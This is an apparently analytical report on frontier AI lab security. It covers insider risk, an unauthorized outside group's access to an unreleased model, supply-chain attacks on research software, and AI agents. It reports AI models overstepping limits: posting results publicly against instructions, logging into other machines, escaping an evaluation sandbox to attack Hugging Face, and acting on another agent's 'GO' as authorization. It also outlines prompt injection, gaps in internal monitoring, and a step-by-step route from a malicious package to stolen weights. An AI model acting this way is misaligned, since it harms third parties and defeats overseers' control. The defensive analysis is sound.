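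The 98% is a guess, and it looks too low when combined with Nevo's other figure. If 300 people were each 98% trustworthy, the chance that none is a thief would be about 0.2%, so nearly every leading lab should have lost its weights to an employee by now. Some thefts may be secret, but it seems more likely that staff at most labs are more reliable than this. His point holds even with a much more generous guess. If each of 300 people is 99.9% trustworthy, there is a 26% chance that at least one is a thief.

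The same calculation shows why approval rules matter as well as headcounts. Go back to 50 people at 98%, and suppose that nobody can reach the weights without one colleague's approval and that honest colleagues always refuse a thief. A theft now needs at least two dishonest people, and the chance of having them is

1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 26%

With two approvers, a theft needs three dishonest people, and the chance falls to about 8%. Cutting the list from 50 people to 20 without any approval rule would leave a 33% chance of at least one dishonest person.

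These figures overstate the risk in one respect, because dishonest employees would also have to find each other and agree to cooperate. More importantly, they understate it because a researcher who plans to steal a checkpoint may also have a legitimate experiment to run on it, and honest colleagues would approve the request. Approval rules work much better against stolen accounts and requests that make no sense than against trusted people with real work to do.

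Delaney and colleagues want labs to report approximate headcounts for each kind of access, including access to versions with reduced safety filters and to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They recommend telling regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details of a lab's defences. That concern is sensible for approval rules and monitoring methods, but a rough headcount alone would be of little use to a thief. Anthropic departs from this advice by sharing the full version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees, though it removes some security information from the public version, partly to keep it from attackers.

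The security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covers "basic insiders" but excludes sophisticated ones and employees working under a foreign state's control. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

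## What does company-wide access to an unreleased model expose?

Labs let their staff use unreleased models through chat windows, coding tools and internal API endpoints. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes wide use of Claude Mythos Preview across the company for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a person following closely.

Much of this work uses agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. OpenAI employees can run a model with access to the internet and company systems once it has passed its tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

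One reason to share a model this widely is that it speeds up work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's disclosure that staff using Mythos Preview had a mean fourfold productivity gain. Even if the true gain is half that, a lab would lose a lot of work every week by keeping the model from its engineers.

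Staff also find faults that planned tests miss. Anthropic's employees complained that early versions of Mythos Preview wrote in dense jargon and that the model kept going with tasks when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the model's training at several points in response.

### What an endpoint gives an intruder

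Someone who only prompts a model doesn't have to pass the controls that protect Anthropic's weights. These controls include approval from a second employee, a rule that only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and a requirement that users of privileged cloud accounts log in every hour. Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard is therefore meant to cover the threat from an employee who can only chat with the model.

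After a lab cuts off an intruder's access to a model, the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An attacker with a few days of the same access could look for vulnerabilities in other software, and would still know about them after losing the account. If a model is dangerous mainly because it finds vulnerabilities, brief access could do a fair part of the harm that people fear from stolen weights, though stolen weights would still be worse.

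An employee's chat account usually holds past conversations too, and at an AI lab those may contain code, results and research plans.

A model can also publish valuable results itself, without any intruder. OpenAI's long-running internal model, which disproved a geometry conjecture, found a better way to train a small language model during a test based on a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the competition's rules and posted the method on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that another company was testing on the same competition.

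Knowing that a model exists is less valuable than having its outputs, but rivals can learn from it how far ahead a lab is. Charnock and colleagues note that details about internal models could reveal a new training run well before release. Even small facts about how a lab names and hosts its models can help someone find an unreleased model's endpoint, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### Endpoints that come closer to the weights

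Research endpoints often do more than take prompts and return text.

Some internal services let staff fine-tune the model. Such a service has to read the original weights and save new ones on the user's behalf, so a flaw in it could expose the weight files more directly than a flaw in a chat interface.

Other endpoints return more than the finished text. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access gives only outputs, and white-box access gives the weights, architecture and training data. Grey-box access lies in between and might include activations (the model's internal activity as it runs) or logits (the scores it gives to every possible next token). For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary endpoint returns one token at each step, while one that exposes every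 logit returns 100,000 numbers. Those numbers are useful to researchers, but they also make it cheaper to train an imitation of the model and might reveal something about its weights.

Links to internal systems are probably the most common complication, because they make the model useful for engineering. Someone who takes over a coding agent's session can have it read code or start jobs with whatever permissions the agent has. Mythos Preview can't manage access controls at Anthropic, but the company acknowledges that it occasionally gives the model "relatively sensitive internal access", which raises the risk of exposing sensitive data. In one replayed test at OpenAI, the long-running model looked for a missing resource by logging in to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried to log in to colleagues' machines, but failed. An intruder controlling the same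 agent would presumably have had the same access, which is much more than a chat window offers.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private Discord chat group began using it without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the report.

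One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, with help from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, one of the security firm's experts, who called the Mythos breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and attributed it to a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials.

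Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre, adds that Anthropic said it had revoked the access, which implies that the access was real. Details of how the group got in come from Bloomberg's source and the group itself.

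The contractors' API key described earlier in connection with the missing biology filters was very likely part of the same incident. That case also came to light in April, and it left Mythos Preview open for about two weeks, which matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. The accounts differ, however, on how many of the users were contractors. If it was the same incident, the group had a version of the model that would have answered dangerous biology questions. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, which may reflect the users' intentions more than Anthropic's controls.

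David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies, and Lindner thought that thousands of their people probably had access. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain this leak, which came through Anthropic's own contractor. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The leak is weak evidence for that, because the group had help from someone inside a vendor. It does suggest that a capable intelligence agency could have used the same route without much difficulty.

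### Why internal endpoints are easy to misuse

A public API has individual customer accounts, billing and filters. A lab may set up an internal endpoint in an afternoon so that a team can start work, and it can easily leave out some of these protections.

Teams often share keys as a shortcut. When twelve people use one key, the log shows which key was used but not who used it. Revoking the key also stops the work of all twelve, so a team may put off doing it. For its most sensitive resources, Anthropic refuses requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. With the same rule on an internal endpoint, a copied key wouldn't work on a stranger's laptop, but it would still work on a machine inside the vendor's approved network.

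Vendor access lets people the lab did not hire use the model, on machines the lab may not manage. After incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models reached real computer systems from an outside evaluator's environment, Anthropic asked every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. Under these practices, evaluators should run tests in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model's API, keep the API keys outside that environment, and check the setup before each evaluation. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion practices for partners using Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

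Filters are often weaker inside a lab too, sometimes for good reasons. An evaluator can't measure how dangerous a model is if a filter blocks every dangerous answer. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a broader complaint from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that labs often run models internally before deploying their internal safeguards. The incidents that prompted his remarks involved evaluations, so they are not good evidence about the chat tool ordinary employees use. But Anthropic disclosed in August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that such accidents were possible before then.

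Monitoring of internal traffic has also been patchy. In April, Anthropic had one automated monitor that read both prompts and answers. It sampled a quarter of the exchanges in which staff's most common agent tools took actions, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that showed signs of tool use, and an extra 0.02% of all traffic. A second monitor covered more of the agents' work but read only the model's output. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks on internal traffic, from probes of the model's internal activity to human responders. These systems mainly look for misbehaviour by the model, so they may not flag an outsider who uses someone else's key to ask ordinary programming questions.

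Access also tends to last longer than the work that required it. A key can keep working after an evaluation ends or a contractor changes projects. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence" among seven categories of security risk from outside testers, along with credential compromise and model theft, and recommend time limits. Their list comes from workshops and consultations with 39 experts and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. Forgotten access seems easier to fix than most of the others, since a key can expire automatically.

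### Reviews before staff get the model

Anthropic previously let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small testing group had access and the model was kept out of agent tools such as Claude Code. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. The team ran a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents through the new model, and security specialists tested whether it would try to steal weights or cryptographic keys. Research leadership reviewed the results before opening the model to wider use.

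The model refused to help with theft of the weights, even under pressure. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic blamed the short window, the difficulty of imitating very long working sessions, and the small number of reviewers, who couldn't reproduce the variety of work across the company. It still considered the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it.

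OpenAI began limited, monitored use of its long-running model but paused access after the model looked for ways around restrictions that earlier models had worked within. The company's existing tests had not predicted this behavior. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that evaluates whole sessions rather than individual actions. It restored limited access several weeks before describing the episode on 20 July 2026.

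OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no figures and a replay does not always produce the same behaviour.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some of this follows from OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, regardless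 of release plans. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity.

These reviews mostly check whether the model is safe to use on the company's systems. They would not have stopped the Discord group, which exploited a vendor's access and did not need the model to misbehave. Similarly, when OpenAI's session monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can decide to continue. This works well when an honest employee is supervising a model that misbehaves, but an intruder using that employee's account could also choose to continue. A review designed with intruders in mind would also cover the endpoint, listing who holds keys, which versions they can reach and when each key expires.

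### Open, staged or need-to-know access

A lab can open a new model to all staff at once, widen access in stages, or limit it to people whose work requires it. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees (an invented figure) and uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, about as long as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. One rough measure of exposure is account-days. An account-day is one day on which one person's account can reach the model.

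| Arrangement | Who has access | Account-days |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 3,000 people for six weeks | 126,000 |
| Staged | 50 people for two weeks, 500 for the next two, then 3,000 | 49,700 |
| Need-to-know | 300 people for six weeks | 12,600 |

Staged access cuts exposure by about 60%, and most of the remaining exposure comes from the last two weeks. Need-to-know access cuts exposure by 90%. A one-day review before open access would cut it by only about 2%. That review is long enough to test the model's behaviour, but it does little to protect against stolen accounts.

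The best argument for company-wide access is that rare faults take heavy use to find. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs. At one in 500,000, a lab needs about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. If each person produces 200 outputs a day, 3,000 people would take two and a half days to produce that many, 300 people would take 25 days, and 50 people would take 150. Automated tests can produce them much faster, but Anthropic's experience suggests that these tests don't yet reproduce the long, messy sessions in which the worst behaviour appears.

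One argument for company-wide access is that if only a few dozen people may use a model, few colleagues can notice what they do with it. Charnock and colleagues mention concerns about the concentration of power inside labs and the misuse of strong internal models without outside oversight.

A lab that opens a model to everyone on the first day finds its faults while thousands of people are already running it on company systems. This is a reason to give access in stages, starting with a small group. OpenAI could pause its long-running model without stopping most of the company's work, partly because few people depended on it. Staging also gives the security team time to find forgotten keys before the number of accounts grows. But the early group has to do varied, realistic work, because safety researchers asking test questions would miss much of what engineers with ordinary deadlines would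 find.

Rare faults take longer to find under need-to-know access, and the policy can weaken security if frustrated staff start sharing accounts. It still suits the versions whose misuse would do the most damage. Few employees need a model without biology filters, an endpoint that returns every logit, or a key that works outside the company's managed tools. For the ordinary version, with filters on and individual logins, staged access looks like the better compromise.

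Outside testers are a harder case because they often need those sensitive versions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce under protocols that include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Working on site should leave fewer keys on other organisations' machines, but it would be hard to extend to the large workforces of data-labelling vendors.

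## How do malicious software packages reach researchers' machines?

Researchers build most experiments from free software that strangers publish. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker who wants a researcher's access hides malicious code in that software, and the code can run on any machine that installs the software. In 2026, both OpenAI and Mistral disclosed that such attacks had reached their developers' devices. Nobody has publicly reported losing a frontier model's weights this way, but these attacks often give outsiders working keys to a company's cloud accounts, and at an AI lab some of those keys may open the storage that holds weights.

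### Why one experiment can need hundreds of packages

A package is a bundle of code that anyone can install with one command. A dependency is a package that another program needs in order to run. A researcher who wants to load a model or plot results usually installs a package instead of writing the code herself. The installer also fetches that package's dependencies, then their dependencies, until nothing is missing.

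A researcher who installs a few packages can end up with hundreds they didn't choose. Suppose an experiment names 6 packages, each of those needs 8 others, and each of those needs 5 more. The installer fetches 6 + 48 + 240 = 294 packages, or somewhat fewer if some appear twice.

People often install packages they have never heard of, because other packages depend on them. LiteLLM, for example, is a tool that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. In *LiteLLM Hack*, the software developer Willison (2026) cites a count of 2,337 other packages that depended on it in March 2026. Of these, 88% specified its version so loosely that they could have pulled in a malicious new release.

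Each package also has people who can publish new versions, and Willison regards each of them as a possible route for an attacker. If each of the 294 packages has two such people, the experiment relies on nearly 600 strangers to keep their accounts secure.

### The main ways in

Some attackers publish a package whose name looks like a popular one and wait for someone to mistype. A newer method is to register package names that AI models have made up when suggesting code. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most of the malware there arrives as new packages like these. A lab can avoid nearly all of it by letting staff install only packages from an approved list.

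A second problem affects organisations that keep their own packages on a private server. If someone registers the name of a private package on PyPI, the installer may download the public package instead. This happened in 2022 to the project behind PyTorch, the most widely used software for AI research.

Attackers can also take over the account of someone who maintains a popular package. In March 2026, they tricked a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package with about 101 million downloads a week, through an elaborate approach aimed at him personally, and used his account to release a malicious version. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) describes how an automated workflow that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran that version. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems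 or intellectual property. Malicious packages can therefore reach a lab through a build machine as well as through a researcher's laptop.

Attackers can also hijack a project's own build system, much as in the SolarWinds hack, so that its official releases carry malicious code. Reviewing the source code or checking where the release came from may not reveal the problem. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) notes that the malicious releases of TanStack's JavaScript packages carried valid signatures and proof of origin.

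The security engineer Filippo Valsorda surveyed the causes of 18 attacks on established open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. According to Willison's summary of the survey, five began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. Four exploited unsafe automated workflows, three came after a maintainer gave control to someone who proved untrustworthy, and one used an expired web domain. The sample is small and includes only attacks that somebody noticed, but more than half of them began with a stolen login or key, and a lab's own staff accounts are vulnerable to the same kind of theft.

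Model files can also contain malicious code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models in pickle, a Python format that can hold both data and instructions, and opening a pickle file can run those instructions. A researcher who downloads a stranger's model and opens it to compare it with the lab's own may therefore run the stranger's code.

### From an installed package to the weights

Malicious code has the permissions of the researcher who runs it, so it can read the files she can read and use the services she is logged in to.

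Malicious packages usually look for credentials first. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware in its March releases searched for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys that let engineers log in to other machines, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attacker. In one of the two malicious versions, the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM after installing it. Trent's *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (2026) cites a security company's estimate that stealing credentials was the main aim in about 52.5% of supply-chain incidents. Credentials are small, so they are easy to send out unnoticed, and they can give access to far more than the machine that held them.

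The table follows the route from a package to the weights and lists defences that could stop the attack at each step.

| Step | What the attacker has afterwards | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine downloads the package | Nothing yet | Pinned versions, a waiting period, an internal mirror |
| The code runs | The user's permissions on that machine | A separate machine for untrusted code; for model files, a safe format |
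| The code finds credentials | Keys and passwords, still inside the lab | Keeping few credentials on the machine |
| The code sends them out | Keys and passwords outside the lab | Limits on outgoing traffic |
| The attacker logs in | Whatever those credentials open | Credentials that expire quickly, approved devices only, a second approver |
| The attacker copies the weights | The model | Interfaces that resist copying, limits on outgoing traffic |

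An attacker can skip several of these steps if the package is part of an experiment that can read the weights. For example, if the researcher with approved access to one checkpoint for 48 hours runs an experiment with 294 packages and one is malicious, its code can read the checkpoint without finding a credential or logging in anywhere. The main remaining obstacle is getting terabytes of data out of the network.

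None of the malware described below seems to have been designed to steal model weights. The code in the 2022 PyTorch attack could not upload files of 99,999 bytes or more, and a one-terabyte model is about ten million times that size. But an attacker who wanted weights could write different code and deliver it the same way.

### Five incidents

| Incident | How long the bad versions were available | Downloads | What the attackers took |
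|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Up to five days | Not in PyTorch's report | Login keys, settings and small personal files |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | About 12 hours and 1 hour for the first two of four versions | No reliable count | Computing power, to mine cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 | Credentials |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Several hours at most | No reliable count | Credentials, including some from OpenAI |
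| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 43 minutes | About 49,000 | Credentials |

The download figures overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

An outsider registered the name of one of PyTorch's private dependencies on PyPI, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead of the private one. PyTorch (2022) reported that this affected people who installed its nightly version, the experimental daily build, on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was unaffected. The malicious code collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, but it ran only if a program loaded the dependency. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Victims could not verify this, so they still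 had to replace their keys.

Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognizing objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes an attack on the library in two rounds. First, the attacker tampered with the project's build system, so the official pipeline published malicious releases. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* dates the first of these to the evening of 4 December and its removal to the next morning. Another malicious version appeared less than four hours after that removal. Then, on 7 December, the attacker published two more versions directly, using an old upload key that the project had never revoked. The malware only mined cryptocurrency, but code in the same position could have stolen the victims' credentials.

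Accounts of the March attack on LiteLLM disagree about its size. LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Willison relayed a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures seem more reliable because it runs the service and published a timeline from upload to removal. LiteLLM also told users to worry about anything installed during a window of more than five hours. The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its code.

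Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was breached through the LiteLLM attack, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the breach may have exposed the labs' training methods, but nobody has established that it did. If this was also the Mercor breach that reportedly helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview, then a malicious package helped outsiders use an unreleased frontier model without infecting any machine at Anthropic.

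In May, an attack on TanStack, a set of packages for building websites, affected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that those employees could use and took what OpenAI called "limited credential material". The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or compromised its intellectual property.

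The same attack spread by itself, using stolen publishing keys to release infected versions of its victims' packages, including Mistral's. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traced the infected packages, which the company provides to customers, to an affected developer device and found no impact on its wider infrastructure. Someone using the name of the hacking group TeamPCP then offered to sell what they claimed was Mistral's code for $25,000, but TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* describes the claim as unverified.

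LiteLLM's second compromise began in May, when someone mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* how this gave the attacker the credentials of the organisation's owner and two engineers.

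A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen credential to start it and another to approve it. Multi-party authorization doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen two people's credentials. The original rule might not have stopped the attack either, because the attacker had the owner's credentials and could have used them to remove it.

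No victim has said that any of these incidents gave attackers access to model weights, and OpenAI and Mistral both investigated and found no evidence that they did. That is fairly good evidence about those two companies, though it depends on their own investigations. The evidence is weaker for the many other organisations that installed the LiteLLM releases. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, found that none had publicly confirmed a breach from the October attack by 26 October, although the attacker had already been testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, probably to run them at the victims' expense. Most of these attackers wanted quick money from as many victims as possible. A state that wanted a lab's weights would have reason to infect fewer machines and attract less attention, so these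 five cases may be a poor guide to how such an attack would look.

### Keeping bad versions out

The easiest defence is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package an experiment uses, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The installer rejects any package that doesn't match the lock file, so it can't automatically install a new malicious release. The March attack on LiteLLM didn't affect customers using its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, because the image fixed its package versions in advance. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the latest version.

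Version numbers alone are weaker than checksums, because someone with a stolen key could add a malicious file to an old release. PyPI closed most of that gap in July 2026 by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. Even with checksums, a lock file protects only until the researcher updates it. If she updates it during the few hours when a bad version is available, the file will record that version and every install from the file will use it. She also has to keep updating it, because old versions have known flaws. This takes work, since the lock file for two packages and their dependencies ran to 519 lines in one of Willison's tests.

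A waiting period, in which the installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days, prevents much of this problem by giving other people time to find and remove malware. The main Python and JavaScript installers now have this setting. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, the TanStack attack and the Ultralytics releases with known removal times. It might not have been enough in the PyTorch case, where the malicious package could have been up to five days old when PyTorch learned about it.

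Waiting to install new releases probably remains useful even if most people do it, because victims aren't the only people looking for malware. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, and an outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. Some attacks may still take longer to detect if everyone waits. People noticed the March attack on LiteLLM because a bug in the malware crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. If everyone had waited three days, perhaps nobody would have noticed until the fourth. Waiting also won't help against malware that stays quiet for weeks.

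The waiting period also has to be set on every machine. OpenAI had begun rolling it out after the Axios attack, but the two devices hit in May didn't have it yet. Suppose a lab has 1,000 machines that each install the latest version of a package once a day, at random times. A bad version that is available for 2 hours 32 minutes would reach about 106 of them. If 98% of the machines have a waiting period, the expected number falls to about two. But an attacker may need only one machine, and the chance that at least one installs the bad version is still 89%.

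Full coverage is easier with an internal mirror, a server that stores copies of approved packages. The lab's machines install from the mirror instead of from the internet, so the lab can enforce the waiting period and scan for malware in one place. A mirror also prevents attacks that rely on look-alike names or on confusion between public and private packages, as long as it doesn't automatically fetch unknown packages from the public library.

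But a mirror that copies each new release immediately will also pass on any malware. It may also keep a bad version after the public library has removed it, which is why Mistral told customers to check their mirrors and caches. The mirror needs protection too, and a package service was involved in the security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. For researchers, the main drawback is having to ask someone to add missing packages. Most will put up with an hour's wait, but if it takes two weeks, they will start looking for ways around the mirror.

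Proof of origin helps against stolen upload keys, but much less against a hijacked build system. In the Ultralytics attack, the later releases lacked it, which helped investigators see that they had come from a stolen upload key. The attack's first releases had it because the project's own pipeline had built them. The malicious TanStack packages also had it.

For model files, the best option is a format that can't contain executable code. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and some labels. It has few drawbacks for researchers, and old files are easy to convert. The conversion should happen on a machine with nothing worth stealing, because it requires opening the old file. PyTorch has also loaded pickle files in a restricted mode by default since 2025, but a flaw disclosed that year had let malicious files get around the restriction in earlier versions. Neither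 measure helps when a model comes with its own Python code and the researcher agrees to run it.

### Limiting what a bad package can reach

Some malicious packages will get through, so a lab also has to limit what they can do.

Stolen credentials are less useful to an attacker if they expire quickly. In the October LiteLLM attack, the thief was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after uploading the package. A credential that lasted one hour would probably have expired by then. If LiteLLM's own master key had expired after a month, it would have been useless long before anyone tried it in October. Short lifetimes don't stop malware that uses a credential automatically within seconds, as the code in the TanStack attack did to spread itself. The Axios malware installed a backdoor, which could let an attacker stay on the machine and collect each new credential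 as it arrives. Short-lived credentials also require researchers to log in more often, and long training jobs need a safe way to renew their access.

Separate machines for untrusted code give the most general protection, because they work regardless of how the malicious code got in. A researcher tries new packages and strangers' models on a machine that has none of the lab's weights, no stored credentials and no route to the rest of the lab, so malicious code can't reach anything useful. A separate folder on her usual laptop would not be enough, because the code could still read her other files.

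Researchers eventually need to use the real model, and a test can't rule out that a package that behaves well for a day on an isolated machine will behave differently on one that holds a valuable checkpoint. Isolation is also inconvenient, because the researcher has to maintain a second environment and work without her usual data and tools. She may also find that a bug appears only with the full-size model.

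A researcher may need a feature from a library released that day. Turning off the waiting period for new packages across the whole installation would also let in any brand-new dependencies. It is safer to exempt only that library and keep every other package at the version in her lock file. She can test the feature on an isolated machine with a small public model, then move the code to a machine with access to the lab's weights three days later, so the delay affects only the part of her experiment that needs the lab's own model. If the library is urgent because it fixes a security flaw, someone should review it and let it through early.

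## What changes when AI agents do the engineering?

A researcher can now ask an AI agent to install a library, write an experiment, run it and fix whatever breaks, instead of doing the work herself. The agent needs much of the access she would have needed, and it uses that access without her watching every step.

### What an agent can reach

A coding agent normally gets a copy of the code repository, a command line for running programs, and credentials for services such as package servers and data storage. A research agent may also be able to start jobs on a training cluster. Without these permissions, an agent can only suggest code for a person to run, which is safer but saves much less time.

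Agents in training or evaluation usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the code it runs. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI wrote that the sandboxes it had used until that July typically offered a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, with separate network controls that varied by task. Many shared a credential for the package service, which has the same drawbacks as a key that a whole team shares.

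An engineer's own coding agent is often less confined, because it works inside her session, with her logins, on the company's real code.

### How agents widen the attack surface

AI agents add to an organisation's attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in, partly because they inherit their users' permissions. If the researcher with a 48-hour permission to read one checkpoint starts a coding agent under her account, the agent can read the checkpoint too, whatever its task, and her two approvers may not have considered that.

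A lab can avoid this by giving each agent its own account, with fewer rights than the person who starts it. The agent could write and debug the experiment using a small public model, and the researcher could then read the code and run it on the checkpoint herself. Reviewing the code is difficult, though, because an agent may produce more in an hour than she can check in a day.

Agents also act on text, and an attacker may have written some of it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for a model in material it will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a code comment. The attacker doesn't need an account at the lab or a program that runs there. A lock file stops a package from changing unnoticed, but nothing similar exists for everything an agent reads.

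OpenAI's July incident is an example of how easily text can sway an agent, although no outsider wrote the text. Agents that were supposed to work separately had started reading one another's messages. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its task did not cover an action against another company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization, and it went ahead. Some other agents read the messages and refused to take part. An attacker who could post in the same place might have swayed an agent in the same way.

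OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training to make models distrust unauthorized instructions. That should help, but with heavy use even small failure rates matter. Suppose 60 people at a lab can reach the weights, and each runs five agent sessions a day for 250 days a year, for a total of 75,000 sessions. If hostile text misleads the agent in one session in 10,000, the lab should expect seven or eight misled sessions a year. At one in a million, the chance of even one in a year is about 7%. These rates are invented, and many misled sessions would do no serious harm, but a lab probably can't rely on the model's judgment alone.

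Agents can also act faster than people can check their work. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, so a team running 20 agents would have 7,200 to check. Labs therefore leave much of the checking to other models. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and can block them.

### What the July 2026 incident showed

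In July 2026, OpenAI models left their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and reached parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and only a few of its staff used, so need-to-know access did little to limit this risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

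The evaluations ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the most the models could do. But the evaluations also lacked the products' instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions. In later experiments, which it called preliminary, OpenAI found that the products' instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even if that figure is right, a few of the hundreds of agents might still have attacked, and one agent's discovery could help all the others.

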